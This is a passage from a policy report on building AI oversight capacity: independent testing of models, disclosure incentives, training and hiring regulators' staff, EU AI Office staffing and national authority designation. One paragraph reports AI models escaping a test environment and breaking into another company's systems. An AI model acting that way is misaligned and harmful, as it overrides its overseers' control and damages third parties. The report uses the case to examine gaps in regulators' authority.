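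Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. That estimate partly reflects a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the improvement, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's penalties. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's power. When plants were less than 50% over the limit, under 10% of responses were this severe. Honest reports therefore changed plants' behavior mainly where a bad report had serious consequences.

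### AI evaluators and their clients

An AI developer that commissions a safety test is usually in the same position as a Gujarati factory, since it chooses and pays the tester and can hire a different one next time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that payment never depend on the result, that auditors disclose their financial ties, and that staff wait before moving between an auditor and a company it has audited. It also recommends limits on the other services that auditors sell to their clients. AEF-1, an early standard for AI evaluations, already requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a client.

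These rules are sensible, but they resemble the safeguards that failed in Gujarat more than the reforms that worked there. A tester can disclose that one developer provides half of its income and still hope to keep that developer as a client. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that auditors' reputations rest on the integrity of their work, but auditors in Gujarat could also profit from a reputation for leniency. The Gujarat study doesn't show that today's AI evaluators falsify results, and well-known nonprofits have more to lose by doing so than a cheap local audit firm. The danger of lenient testing will probably grow as more commercial testers compete on price for smaller clients.

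Repeat checks should transfer well to AI because a second tester can examine exactly the same version of a model, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day. Large differences between two testers' results would reveal carelessness as well as dishonesty. An overseer could also secretly train a model to have a dangerous skill, send it to testers and see which of them found the skill.

A central pool also seems affordable. Suppose, for illustration, that testing one model costs $60,000 and that 20 small developers each release two models a year. Testing all 40 models would cost $2.4 million, and repeating a fifth of the tests would add $480,000, for an average of $72,000 per model. Governments or a levy on large developers could pay part of this. Setting a low fee to save money would be a mistake, because testers could then cover their costs only by doing less work.

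Random assignment is harder because so few organisations can test for severe risks, and one that specialises in biology cannot run a hacking test. The pool's manager could instead choose among the qualified testers for each kind of risk, so that the developer at least does not choose its own tester. Where only one tester is qualified, repeat checks by a government institute would have to be the main safeguard.

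### Pressure on developers below the legal thresholds

Even an honest report may change little at a small AI developer. Many such companies fall below the thresholds at which American state laws require a safety framework, so a bad test result may bring no penalty, and the pressure to act on it would have to come from other organisations.

Large customers are the most obvious source of pressure. A bank or hospital could refuse to buy a model until an approved tester had examined it, and a small developer that gets a third of its revenue from one client would probably comply. The lead-paint experiment shows how much the form of the pressure matters. The least effective letter told contractors that the retailer Home Depot hired only certified firms. For most of them this was a chance of extra work, whereas a demand from an existing customer threatens income a firm already has. Home Depot had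 adopted the policy under a settlement with the EPA, so the pressure originally came from a regulator.

Customers mostly want protection from harms that would reach them, such as leaked data or bad medical advice. They have much less reason to pay for tests of whether a model could help a stranger make a weapon.

Insurers have a broader interest because they pay for damage to third parties. An insurer could charge less to a developer that tests its models, and could send a specialist to advise on the weaknesses. In workplace safety, insurers can base such discounts on many years of injury claims. There is no similar record for rare AI disasters, and the damage could far exceed the limit of any policy. An insurer may therefore exclude severe AI risks from its cover, which would give the developer no new reason to reduce them.

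Investors could make outside testing a condition of a funding round, before the company has any customers to lose. But they profit from a fast launch, and a founder with several offers can choose the investor who requires less testing.

Cloud providers may be best placed to reduce severe risks, because nearly every small developer rents computing power to train its models. A provider could require a dangerous-capability test after any training run above a certain size, even for developers that release their models openly and have no paying customers. Competition is again the obstacle, since a developer could move to a provider with looser terms. Providers that build AI models themselves would also see sensitive information about their rivals, so an independent tester should receive the results and tell the provider only whether the developer has met the condition.

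The EU's code of practice puts formal pressure on signatories of any size, but its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. It could affect other developers indirectly if their customers begin to ask for the same tests.

Advice and pressure would probably work best together. For example, a bank could give a supplier six months to pass a security test and pay for the supplier to join a consulting group in the meantime. The supplier would then have a reason to attend, and the consultants would know which problems to work on first.

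### Separating advisers from inspectors

A small developer will hesitate to show its worst test results to someone who can fine it. In Ontario, publicly funded workplace safety associations gave the advice and ministry inspectors enforced the law. Washington State runs both services in one department but sends consultants who issue no citations. In Norway, the inspectors themselves led the workshops. None of the studies tested which arrangement makes firms most candid.

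Advisers who work outside the regulator cannot require a firm to fix a problem, and the regulator may never learn about a weakness that they see at every firm they visit. But combining advice and enforcement can weaken enforcement. Short and colleagues cite research on wastewater that found tough measures lose some of their effect when the regulator's general approach becomes more cooperative.

Washington's terms seem a good compromise for AI. A developer could ask for a confidential review without risking a fine for what the adviser found, as long as it fixed serious problems by an agreed date. The adviser would inform the regulator only if the developer missed the deadline or people were in immediate danger. Advisers could also publish the most common faults without naming the developers.

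In the EU, smaller signatories of the code may ask the AI Office for help with testing, but the same office enforces the rules on their models. A company that admits it cannot run a required test is therefore telling its regulator that it may be breaking the rules. To address this, the office could give the support work to a separate team and state in writing what that team may pass on.

Private testers face a similar choice between helping and checking. A small developer benefits if its tester also teaches its engineers and suggests fixes, but a tester who designed a safeguard is a poor judge of whether it works. Requiring two firms for every release would be expensive, but a second tester could repeat one test in five, as in Gujarat, which would leave the first free to teach.

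### Disclosing a problem without penalty

Some problems come to light only if the firm reports them. Under its Audit Policy, the EPA has since 1995 reduced or cancelled penalties for companies that disclose and correct their own violations. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) sets out some of the conditions. The violation cannot be part of a repeated pattern or threaten serious harm, and a company that did not find it through systematic self-checks gets only a 75% reduction. The reduction applies only to the part of the fine that reflects how serious the violation was. Critics objected that the policy is a guideline, so companies have no enforceable right to the lower fine.

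The policy's record is discouraging. A research project's summary on the EPA's website reports that studies of the policy suggest it does not improve compliance. Simple arithmetic may explain part of this. Let *F* be the fine, *p* the chance that the regulator would discover the violation anyway, and *r* the share of the fine that it waives for disclosure. Staying silent costs the firm *pF* on average, while disclosure costs (1 − *r*)*F*. Disclosure is therefore cheaper only if

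*p* > 1 − *r*

With a 75% penalty reduction, a firm saves money by confessing only if it has more than a one in four chance of getting caught. The cost of fixing the problem raises that threshold. Where inspections are as rare as in the lead-paint programme, even a generous reduction gives firms little financial reason to come forward.

The law should therefore guarantee that an AI regulator that rarely inspects waives the whole penalty for problems that a developer finds and reports promptly. The developer would have to preserve the evidence and fix the fault by a set date, and would lose the protection if it hid the same fault later. The EPA excludes every problem that might cause serious harm, which would be a poor rule for AI because a regulator most needs reports of those problems. It would be better to waive the whole penalty when a developer reports a dangerous test result before release,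 and only reduce it once somebody has been hurt. The developer should still owe compensation to victims in either case.

Many small developers face no fines and would worry more about losing a customer or an investor. They need a promise of confidentiality, at least until they have fixed the fault. If the same weakness affects other companies' models, the regulator can warn those companies without saying who found it.

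## Training, hiring and lending specialists to regulators

Repeat checks and confidential disclosures are useful only if somebody at the regulator understands them. Suppose a developer reports that its model, with the safeguards removed, completed a third of a set of hacking tasks. An official has to judge whether that is alarming, whether the testers gave the model the tools it needed, and what to ask next. If nobody at the regulator can do this, it can train one of its staff, hire a specialist or borrow one.

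### From the classroom to changed work

The most useful evidence on training officials comes from outside AI. *Using Training to Build Capacity for Development* (2008), by the World Bank's independent evaluators, studied the courses the bank paid for in poorer countries, at about $720 million a year. Over 90% of the money went to courses within larger projects, such as a school-building programme that also trained teachers. The rest went to the bank's training arm, the World Bank Institute. The evaluators surveyed 548 former trainees in six countries and examined 37 training programmes in four.

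Most of the courses taught people something, but only about half led to much change at work. In the survey, 60% of project trainees and 50% of institute trainees reported substantial improvements in their main tasks. The learning was often modest. In 45 of the institute's courses, average test scores rose from 43% before the course to 53% after, and in about one in five the gain was not statistically significant.

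The evaluators asked the trainees whose work had changed less why that was:

| Reason | Project courses | Institute courses |
|---|---|---|
| What they learned had little to do with their main work | 44% | 57% |
| They lacked the resources or support to apply it | 13% | 17% |
| They did not know how to apply it | 11% | 5% |
| They learned little that was new | 7% | 9% |
| Other or don't know | 24% | 12% |

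Many of these courses failed because the organisers had picked the wrong people or the wrong content. Some ministries used places as rewards, since trainees received daily allowances or a study tour. Others sent whoever they could spare. One trainee in Bangladesh estimated that 30% of those on the course needed it for their work, 30% were there to represent their ministries and 40% to fill seats. An AI regulator could avoid much of this by offering places only to staff who are already handling a case involving an AI system.

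The courses were also short. Nearly all those the evaluators examined in the field lasted less than five days, and about half of the surveyed trainees thought the course had covered too much for the time. Only about half had spent significant time on practical exercises. Someone learning to judge AI tests would need to work through real test records, including some that look sound but aren't, and a two-day overview of the AI Act leaves no time for that.

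What happened after the course mattered at least as much. In the survey, support from managers and colleagues best predicted whether training changed a person's work. Training can also come too early. In Burkina Faso, government personnel managers learned to evaluate staff performance long before the government decided to introduce such evaluations. European authorities could easily repeat this mistake. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the EU has postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk AI systems to December 2027. An inspector who took a course on those rules in 2025 will have forgotten much of it before the first case arrives.

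Two courses in the same Bangladeshi export project show how design can affect results. A consulting firm taught trade analysis to the staff of the country's tariff commission, but the course changed their work very little. It was mostly theory, the commission's leaders changed often and showed little interest in reform, and trainees got too little help afterwards. The revenue board's staff learned to use new customs software through practical exercises, and United Nations consultants then stayed for two years to help them, with much better results. Part of the difference comes from the subject, since analysing trade policy is harder than using software, and supervising AI developers is more like policy analysis.

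The World Bank's management objected that only 23% of the trainees contacted had answered the survey (11% in Mexico), and that the evaluators could judge the effect on institutions for only 21 of the 37 programmes. It also argued that some courses are only meant to inform people, so it is unfair to expect every course to change how they work. The low response rate is a serious problem, and it could well have made the results look better than they were, because people who found a course useful are probably more willing to answer questions about it. The evaluation also had no comparison group, and the trainees included teachers, health workers and farmers. "About half" is therefore only a rough starting estimate for AI regulators. The reasons for failure seem more likely to apply to them, since they concern managers, timing and the choice of participants.

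### Current AI courses for officials

The UN Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence keeps a list of courses and fellowships across the UN system. Many of them teach officials to use AI rather than to supervise it. UNESCO's AI Ethics Action Cohorts, a six-month programme for public officials in Africa and small island states, is among the closest to a regulator's needs. Participants work with a mentor on a real problem from their own country, using UNESCO's methods for assessing AI systems and a country's readiness for AI. The programme avoids several of the faults that the World Bank's evaluators found, because its content is relevant to participants and support continues for months. It could still fail if participants return to managers who have no plans to use the assessments.

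UNESCO has also trained judges, prosecutors and other court staff from more than 165 countries in the responsible use of AI. That reach is impressive, but the working group gives no results for this programme or for the cohorts. UNESCO could look for results by asking each participant's manager, six months after the course, for one decision the official handled differently because of the training, and then checking the file.

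*The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (Gomes, 2026) describes a course of five four-hour classes on using AI, given to public servants in Brazil's Federal District. It is one of the few AI courses for officials with any outcome data. At a health department office that handles disciplinary cases, the average processing time fell by 18.2%, from about 18 days to under 15, and at a second office it fell by 50%.

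These figures come from the government's case-management system, so they are better evidence than a satisfaction survey. But there was no comparison group, and Gomes designed the method, taught the course and managed both offices, so it is impossible to separate the effect of the course from that of an energetic new manager. In the first office, the year before the course also included a rush of cases close to their legal deadlines. Faster processing would also be a poor measure for an AI regulator, because its staff could speed up by asking companies fewer questions.

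### Staff who leave

Even a good course has a limited effect if the people who took it soon leave. Suppose a regulator trains *t* people a year and a share *q* of its trained staff leaves each year. The number of trained staff stops growing when departures equal arrivals, that is, when *qN* = *t*, so in the long run

*N* = *t*/*q*

| Share leaving each year | Average stay | Trained staff with 10 trained a year | With 20 trained a year |
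|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 100 | 200 |
| 25% | 4 years | 40 | 80 |
| 50% | 2 years | 20 | 40 |

A regulator that trains ten people a year will eventually have 40 trained staff if a quarter of them leave each year, and 20 if half do. Halving the departure rate therefore adds as many trained staff as doubling the number of courses. If only half of trainees change how they work, as in the World Bank's survey, the training will have made a difference to about 20 of the 40.

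AI makes this worse because knowledge of it goes out of date quickly. If a quarter of trained staff leave each year and another quarter stay but fall out of date, the regulator loses half its useful expertise annually and is back to 20. Short refresher courses for existing staff may then be better value than training beginners.

Training can also increase departures, because it makes staff more attractive to other employers. The World Bank's evaluators warned that these departures can weaken a public body, and suggested salary bonuses or a local capacity to keep training newcomers. In *EU AI Act Enforcement Hampered By Lack of Funding, Expertise*, Riley (2025) reports that Kai Zenner, a European Parliament adviser, warned that technology companies that pay far more are hiring away the technical talent that member states short of money need to regulate AI. Zenner expected authorities to need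 at least two to three years to build the capacity to regulate AI. There seem to be no published figures on how fast AI specialists leave these authorities, although each authority could calculate its own rate from its payroll.

Reducing staff turnover would not save a regulator enough on training to fund much of a raise. Suppose it wants 40 trained staff and training costs €10,000 a person. If half of them leave each year, it spends €200,000 a year training replacements, and if a quarter leave, it spends €100,000. The saving is €2,500 a year per trained employee, which is unlikely to keep staff from joining an AI company. The better reason to pay staff to stay is that they gain experience no course can replace. An inspector in her fourth year, for example, has seen how companies answer awkward questions.

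### How many people work at the EU AI Office

Hiring specialists gives a regulator skills that its existing staff would take years to learn. The EU AI Office is the most closely watched attempt, but published figures for its staff size range from about 35 to about 145, mostly because sources count different things.

The largest figure covers the whole EU AI Office, including units that promote AI research and innovation. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024), the Commission planned for more than 140 staff from the start, in June 2024. The office still had just over 125 people in autumn 2025, when Transformer reported that it hoped to add another 35 by the end of the year. In August 2026, Dagens PS's Swedish report *EU blir världens AI-polis* quoted a Commission official's figure of around 145.

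Two of the office's six units do most of the enforcement: the regulation and compliance unit, and the AI safety unit, which supervises the most advanced models. Politis reported that they had 71 staff between them when the enforcement powers began in August 2026. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) gave 36 people for the safety unit and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* gave 37, which leaves about 35 for compliance.

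Other counts of the safety unit are slightly higher. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reports that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Parliament, some time before August, that the unit had over 40 people. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites a New York Times figure of about 40 from late September. The difference is too small to matter much, and may be because people left and joined between counts or because the Commission included trainees and borrowed staff.

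| What the figure counts | People | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The whole AI Office | About 145 | August 2026 |
| The compliance and safety units | 71 | August 2026 |
| The safety unit | 36 to just over 40 | 2026 |
| New posts planned for the two units | About 40 | During 2027 |
| Recommended staff for supervising general-purpose AI | At least 160 | By 2030 |

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises the new posts, which are for technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals. They depend on the EU's 2027 budget, and the Commission may postpone or cancel them. Fortune (2026) mentioned 38 additional staff in the same weeks, probably for the same posts. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* gives a figure of 53, but the plan it describes also covers a regulatory sandbox. Adding the three sources'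 figures would almost certainly count some posts twice.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) attributes the recommendation of 160 staff to the think tank Pour Demain. The figure covers the supervision of general-purpose AI, so it should be compared with the 71 people in the two units, not the office's total of 145. Even 71 is probably too high, because the compliance unit has other duties. If the Commission fills all 40 posts and nobody leaves, the units will have 111 people at the end of 2027. Growing from there to 160 by the end of 2030 would take about 16 extra people a year. If 15% of the staff also left each year, the office would have to hire about 37 people a year for three years, nearly matching its 2027 hiring plan each time.

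Officials and legislators disagree about whether the present staff is enough. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission says that the office has the structures and skills it needs. It intends to rely mainly on technical discussions with developers and to use its formal powers if those discussions fail. Five members of the European Parliament from different parties wrote to the Commission in May that the office's resources did not match its tasks. A simple calculation supports their view. If ten developers are subject to the safety rules and each must manage four kinds of risk, there are 40 combinations of developer and risk, and 36 people could not provide one full-time person for each, even if nobody spent time writing guidelines or answering Parliament.

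But more staff would not solve all of the office's problems. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. As Uuk notes, the AI Act generally exempts tests done before a model's release, so it was unclear whether the office could act. Of the four inputs, the office was short of authority in this case, and hiring another 40 specialists would not have clarified its powers.

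### Pay, contracts and slow hiring

Pay is the most obvious obstacle to hiring specialists. The AI Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, with very low taxes, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn over a million dollars a year, according to Transformer. No plausible change to the EU's pay scales would close that gap. Some specialists still accept the lower salary, and the safety unit has recruited a researcher from Oxford and RAND, a Google employee and a scientist from Britain's AI Security Institute. The office therefore mainly needs to avoid losing people who are willing to come.

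The European Commission's procedures make it difficult to hire specialists quickly. In March 2024 the Commission invited applications from technology specialists, and that December the European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024) described that recruitment as still under way. During such delays, suitable candidates take other jobs. If 15% of them did so each month, 72% would still be available after two months but only 23% after nine, and those who remained would be unlikely to be the best.

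The 2026 call has some of the same problems. Candidates must register in a central EU database, submit a separate form by September and then wait for a vacancy that may arise at any time in 2027. The Commission may invite those who seem a good match to a multiple-choice test, an interview or both, but it does not have to hire those who succeed.

Recruits get a one-year contract, which the office can extend to six years at most. In the long run, the office would have to replace six or seven of the 40 every year because of this limit, even if nobody resigned. It would lose them when they had become most useful, unless they found another kind of post in the Commission.

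Applicants must also be EU citizens. Transformer also describes informal pressure to balance nationalities. A European Commission (2025) vacancy notice encourages applications from 15 under-represented countries but reserves no posts for them, so this pressure is probably less of an obstacle than the citizenship rule. That rule excludes most of the world's AI specialists, and many European specialists have moved to the United States or prefer London or Paris to Brussels.

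Leadership posts took the longest to fill. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, an experienced EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still vacant the following autumn. The Oxford professor Alessandro Abate now holds it. Leadership vacancies also slow other hiring, because good specialists want to know who they will work for.

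Britain's institute, founded in 2023, grew much faster. By August 2025 it had about 250 staff, around 90 of them technical, including senior people from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Transformer's explanations are that the institute could pay more than usual civil service rates, that it accepts nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs, and that the government freed it from much of its ordinary bureaucracy. It also started with £100 million, over twice the AI Office's initial budget. Because the institute had all these advantages at once, the comparison cannot show which mattered most.

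The institute also differs from a regulator in that it studies and tests models but enforces no law, so it can offer researchers work close to what they did before. An enforcement office also needs people to manage case files, meet legal deadlines and defend decisions in court, which researchers may find less appealing. Britain's example is therefore most relevant to hiring a regulator's technical staff. A government could give its AI regulator a testing unit with its own pay scale and hiring rules, and leave the lawyers and case managers in the ordinary civil service. This would cause some resentment between colleagues on very different salaries, but would take far less political effort than reforming pay for the whole administration.

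Even under the existing rules, the AI Office could quickly start holding interviews every month instead of waiting for a vacancy, giving candidates a decision date, and telling them early which unit they would join. These changes would be a small burden compared with leaving a post empty for a year.

### What a borrowed specialist leaves behind

A regulator that cannot hire a specialist may be able to borrow one through a secondment or by hosting an embedded adviser, who works inside the regulator under a contract with a donor or consultancy. Some fellowships also place specialists in public bodies at a foundation's expense, while others, including several on the UN list, teach people who are already officials.

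Borrowing a specialist is fast and usually cheap for the regulator, because somebody else pays the salary. How much expertise the regulator retains afterwards depends mostly on whether one of its own employees, often called a counterpart, does the work alongside the specialist.

In a hypothetical case, an authority borrows an AI evaluator for nine months. If she works alone, she examines 12 systems and leaves 12 reports. If she works with one of the authority's inspectors, they examine only eight. The inspector watches for the first three months, leads the easier cases for the next three, and leads all of them for the last three while she checks his work. If he can then examine eight systems a year by himself, the authority makes up the four-system difference within six months and gains from then on.

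The counterpart may leave as well. If 25% of staff leave each year, a given person has a 56% chance of still being there after two years. With two counterparts, there is an 81% chance that at least one remains, provided their departures are unrelated. Two people may be half of a small authority's technical staff, so it might involve the second only in the hardest cases.

The World Bank's evaluators saw this approach work in Bangladesh. The United Nations consultants who supported the new customs software also prepared the revenue board's staff to train colleagues after the consultants left. At the country's central bank, courses came with long-term advisers, equipment and extra pay for the participants, and the governor strongly supported the programme. The programme produced a policy analysis unit whose work the evaluators rated highly. But donors were still paying when the evaluators saw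 the unit, so its success does not show that it could survive on the bank's ordinary salaries.

Before a borrowed specialist arrives, an authority should name a counterpart on its staff and free that person from some of their other work, which is usually the main burden of a secondment. It should also ask in advance for test scripts, notes on borderline cases and a list of useful contacts, all stored in its own systems. In the last month of the loan, the counterpart could handle a case without help while the specialist is still there to find mistakes. If the counterpart cannot do it, the authority should extend the loan or buy the service permanently.

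A small country could also lend an inspector to Britain's institute or the AI Office for six months, where she would see more advanced tests than she would in years at home. Her home authority would have to manage without her in the meantime, and the host might offer her a job.

### Specialists from AI companies

The people who know most about advanced models work for the companies that build them. A regulator that borrows staff from those companies gets current knowledge at little cost but risks regulatory capture.

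Most of that risk probably doesn't come from dishonesty. An engineer on loan from a large developer will return to it in a year and would prefer not to annoy her future managers. Even if she ignores this, she may regard her employer's way of testing models as the normal one and write it into the regulator's guidance. Smaller developers would then have to follow methods designed for a company with a hundred times their staff. She will also see rivals' confidential documents and learn which checks the regulator cannot carry out.

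Someone who resigned from a company to join a regulator has a weaker conflict of interest than someone on loan. The specialists the AI Office and the British institute recruited from Google and OpenAI no longer depend on those companies for their salaries, though they may still own shares or hope to return. There seems to be no study of how former or seconded industry staff affect AI regulators' decisions, so regulators have to rely on judgement when choosing safeguards.

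| Safeguard | What it does | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the specialist off cases about the employer and its rivals | Removes the most direct conflict | May leave little work if the regulator supervises few companies |
| Pay the salary from public funds or a neutral pool | Weakens the tie to the lender | The regulator loses the main saving |
| Allow teaching and tool-building but no decisions | Keeps judgement with permanent staff | Leaves them to handle the hardest cases without help |
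| Restrict access to files | Protects other companies' secrets | Takes time to manage and slows the work |
| Require a waiting period before a return to industry | Reduces the value of favours and of inside knowledge | Deters applicants, and somebody has to pay them meanwhile |
| Publish the names, lenders and duties of borrowed staff | Lets outsiders notice a pattern | Little money, though some lenders may withdraw |

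The first safeguard, keeping seconded staff away from their employer's products and those of its competitors, is easier to apply in a market with many suppliers. An authority that supervises hundreds of suppliers of medical software can easily find a seconded engineer other products to review. At the AI Office, the same rule would leave her with almost no cases, because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models and they all compete with one another.

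A waiting period makes short loans of specialists expensive. If a regulator pays a specialist €100,000 a year for one year of work and six months of waiting, the year of work costs €150,000. The same six months add only 10% to the cost of a five-year appointment, so a waiting period suits hired staff better than specialists on loan.

The EU already applies stricter rules to some outside experts. According to CADE's *EU seeks experts for new scientific panel to oversee AI Act implementation*, the panel's 60 members serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms and must be independent of AI providers. The independence requirement protects the panel's credibility but excludes many of the people with recent experience of training the largest models. Some academics and nonprofits also have conflicts of interest, because they depend on AI companies for research money or access to models.

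A regulator should borrow specialists from universities, government testing institutes and other regulators for investigations and decisions about particular companies, even if those specialists are slightly less up to date than company engineers. Company engineers are most useful for teaching, where the regulator's permanent staff can compare what several companies tell them. For example, a regulator could invite engineers from three rival developers to analyse the same test records separately, then have its own inspectors ask each of them what the other two missed.

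## Building a regulator's working procedures

A well-trained inspector can do little if nobody has decided which cases are hers, what she may demand from a company or who signs the decision. Suppose a trade union complains that a warehouse firm uses cameras to read its workers' emotions. The EU has banned this practice since February 2025, with a few exceptions, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. To enforce the ban, the inspector needs five things that training cannot provide.

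| What the authority needs | The question in this case | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| A legal mandate | Does the complaint belong to the AI authority, the data protection authority or the labour inspectorate? | Each waits for the others, or a court cancels the decision |
| Powers to obtain information | Can she demand the technical file from the firm that supplied the cameras? | She has to rely on the sales brochure |
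| A case procedure | Who registers the complaint, how long does the company have to reply, and who approves a fine? | The complaint stays in an inbox, or the company wins an appeal because nobody heard its side |
| Records of past decisions | Has the authority already decided whether detecting tiredness counts as reading emotions? | Two inspectors give two companies opposite answers |
| Independence | Can a minister who wants the warehouse's jobs stop the case? | Companies learn to telephone the minister |

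EU law supplies some of this. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists access to a provider's documents, data sets and source code among the authorities' powers, and says that anyone may complain to them. A national law or decree must still name the body that holds these powers. Under Article 70, as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), that body must act independently and without bias, and must have enough permanent staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and technical standards. Every two years each state must tell the Commission how much money and staff its authorities have and whether this is adequate. Because the states are judging themselves, these reports will have the same weaknesses as the Turing Institute's self-assessment.

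Article 70 does not describe the steps of a case, so each authority has to work out most of its own routine. Record-keeping is the easiest part to neglect because it saves no time on the first case. As an invented example, suppose an authority takes 15 working days to decide what counts as reading emotions, but only two to apply an earlier decision that was properly recorded. Ten similar cases then take 33 working days with good records and 150 without them. Good records save more time where staff turnover is high, because the person who remembers the first case may leave before a similar one comes up.

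### Authorities named in law and authorities that can run a case

Most EU states have not finished the first step, naming an authority. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek newspaper's account from November, reports that 16 of the 27 had still not fully complied 15 months after the August 2025 deadline. Six of these (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia) had not chosen an authority. The Commission confirmed that the other ten had made provisional decisions that still needed formal approval.

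Other counts differ because they cover different things. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) mapped 72 bodies with a role under the Act in 30 European countries, including 41 market surveillance authorities.

| Date in 2026 | What the source counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March | Contact points on the Commission's list (Marcelin) | 8 of 27 states |
| June | States that had named both required authorities (Future of Life Institute) | 9 of 27 states |
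| September | Bodies with a role under the Act (Cabas Arráiz) | 72 in 30 countries |
| November | States not reported as late (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος) | 11 of 27 states |

The September map classes Austria and Belgium as countries with a single central authority, although neither had appointed one by November. Austria has an AI service desk at its broadcasting and telecoms regulator, and the government planned for the desk to become the supervisor eventually. Until then, it can answer a company's questions but cannot investigate the company. In July the Austrian opposition party Grüne (2026) complained that the government had spent a year arguing about who should be responsible, and that nobody in the country could enforce the deepfake labelling rules that were about to take effect.

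The Future of Life Institute counted Hungary as complete in June because a decree had made the Minister for Enterprise Development the market surveillance authority. The November count, however, lists Hungary among the states with no authority. Its status may have changed in between, or the two counts may use different criteria. Even if the decree stands, a minister whose job is to help businesses grow is an odd choice for a post that requires independence from them.

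A state can also comply formally and still be far from ready, so counting designated authorities can overstate its readiness. Ireland was one of the first six states to name its authorities. According to Mondaq's *Ireland Adopts Distributed Model For AI Oversight*, it announced 15 in September 2025, but five still needed a legal amendment to gain powers over AI. All 15 were to share technical experts through a new national AI office, but the experts were not yet in place and the office needed a separate act of parliament.

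A mock complaint would test readiness better than any of these counts. An outside body could send every authority the same complaint about an imaginary product and record how many days pass before a named official drafts a request for the company's documents. An authority that takes two weeks is probably ready for a real case. If an authority replies after three months only to ask which ministry the complaint was meant for, it isn't ready, even if the decree makes it responsible for such cases.

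### What unready authorities cost companies

Companies need answers from the authorities that supervise them. In *If The Authorities Do Not Have Sufficient Resources*, Tervo, Väyrynen and Iivari (2026) studied the early stages of Finland's work on Article 70 and found that the authorities were a source of uncertainty for the companies they would supervise. The title comes from a remark that authorities without enough resources could become a bottleneck and hold back the use of AI. The researchers advise governments to assess a body's capacities before giving it the job, and authorities to set up ways of working together.

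Finland divided AI supervision among many existing regulators, including those for energy, medicines and transport, and its law took effect in January 2026, five months late. A company that makes an AI system for hospital logistics might reasonably wonder which regulators would supervise it and whether they would agree. The research covers only one country, so it cannot show how much investment such doubts delay. But Finland has a capable civil service, and the problem is probably at least as serious in countries with less administrative capacity.

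The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. The legislators wrote that delays in national structures and technical standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

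One reason is that the authorities' work has to follow a fixed order, since some high-risk systems need an independent assessment before sale and only a notifying authority can approve the assessors. Euronews (2025) quoted Hanane Taidi, head of the assessors' trade association, as saying that the system could not fully work until states had these structures in place. As a stopgap, the July amendment lets assessors already approved under certain product-safety laws also check high-risk AI in the products those laws cover for 18 months, under certain conditions.

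The postponement gives authorities time to practise on simpler cases, but it also leaves some high-risk systems permanently outside the Act. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system that goes on sale before the new date falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years.

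Some governments that are behind schedule would prefer not to build an authority of this kind. ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework* reports that Estonia's justice and digital minister, Liisa Pakosta, wants central oversight at EU level instead, and does not expect the national decisions until the next parliament convenes. That is a reasonable position for a country of 1.4 million people, but it leaves Estonians with little protection in the meantime.

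The Commission can take states that are late to court, and Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, has asked it to start proceedings. Legal pressure would probably get authorities designated quickly, because a government can issue a decree in weeks. It would do much less to help those authorities handle the warehouse complaint, and it might encourage governments to stop once they have made a designation they can show the Commission.

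### Copying the form without the function

The development researchers Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock have described this pattern in many poorer countries. In *Looking Like a State* (2013) they call it "isomorphic mimicry", after harmless snakes that evolved the colours of venomous ones. A government passes a model procurement law or sets up an anti-corruption agency that resembles a successful foreign one, but officials go on working as before.

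The researchers attribute this to incentives. Donors and international bodies can easily check whether a law or an agency exists, but it takes years to see whether it works. Governments that pass the expected laws and create the expected agencies therefore receive money and approval whether or not anything improves. When the reform disappoints, people blame poor implementation and start the next project with another imported model. The researchers add that a new organisation can collapse if it is given duties it cannot yet handle, which they call "premature load bearing". Its staff may respond by ignoring the official procedure or selling exemptions from it.

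Some of the supporting evidence comes from public finance. In *How Far Have Public Financial Management Reforms Come in Africa?* (2010), Andrews compared assessments of 31 African countries. The countries were better at preparing budgets than at carrying them out, and better at passing laws and creating procedures than at following them. Mimicry would produce this pattern, but so would an honest reform that was only half finished, since a law usually has to come before the practice.

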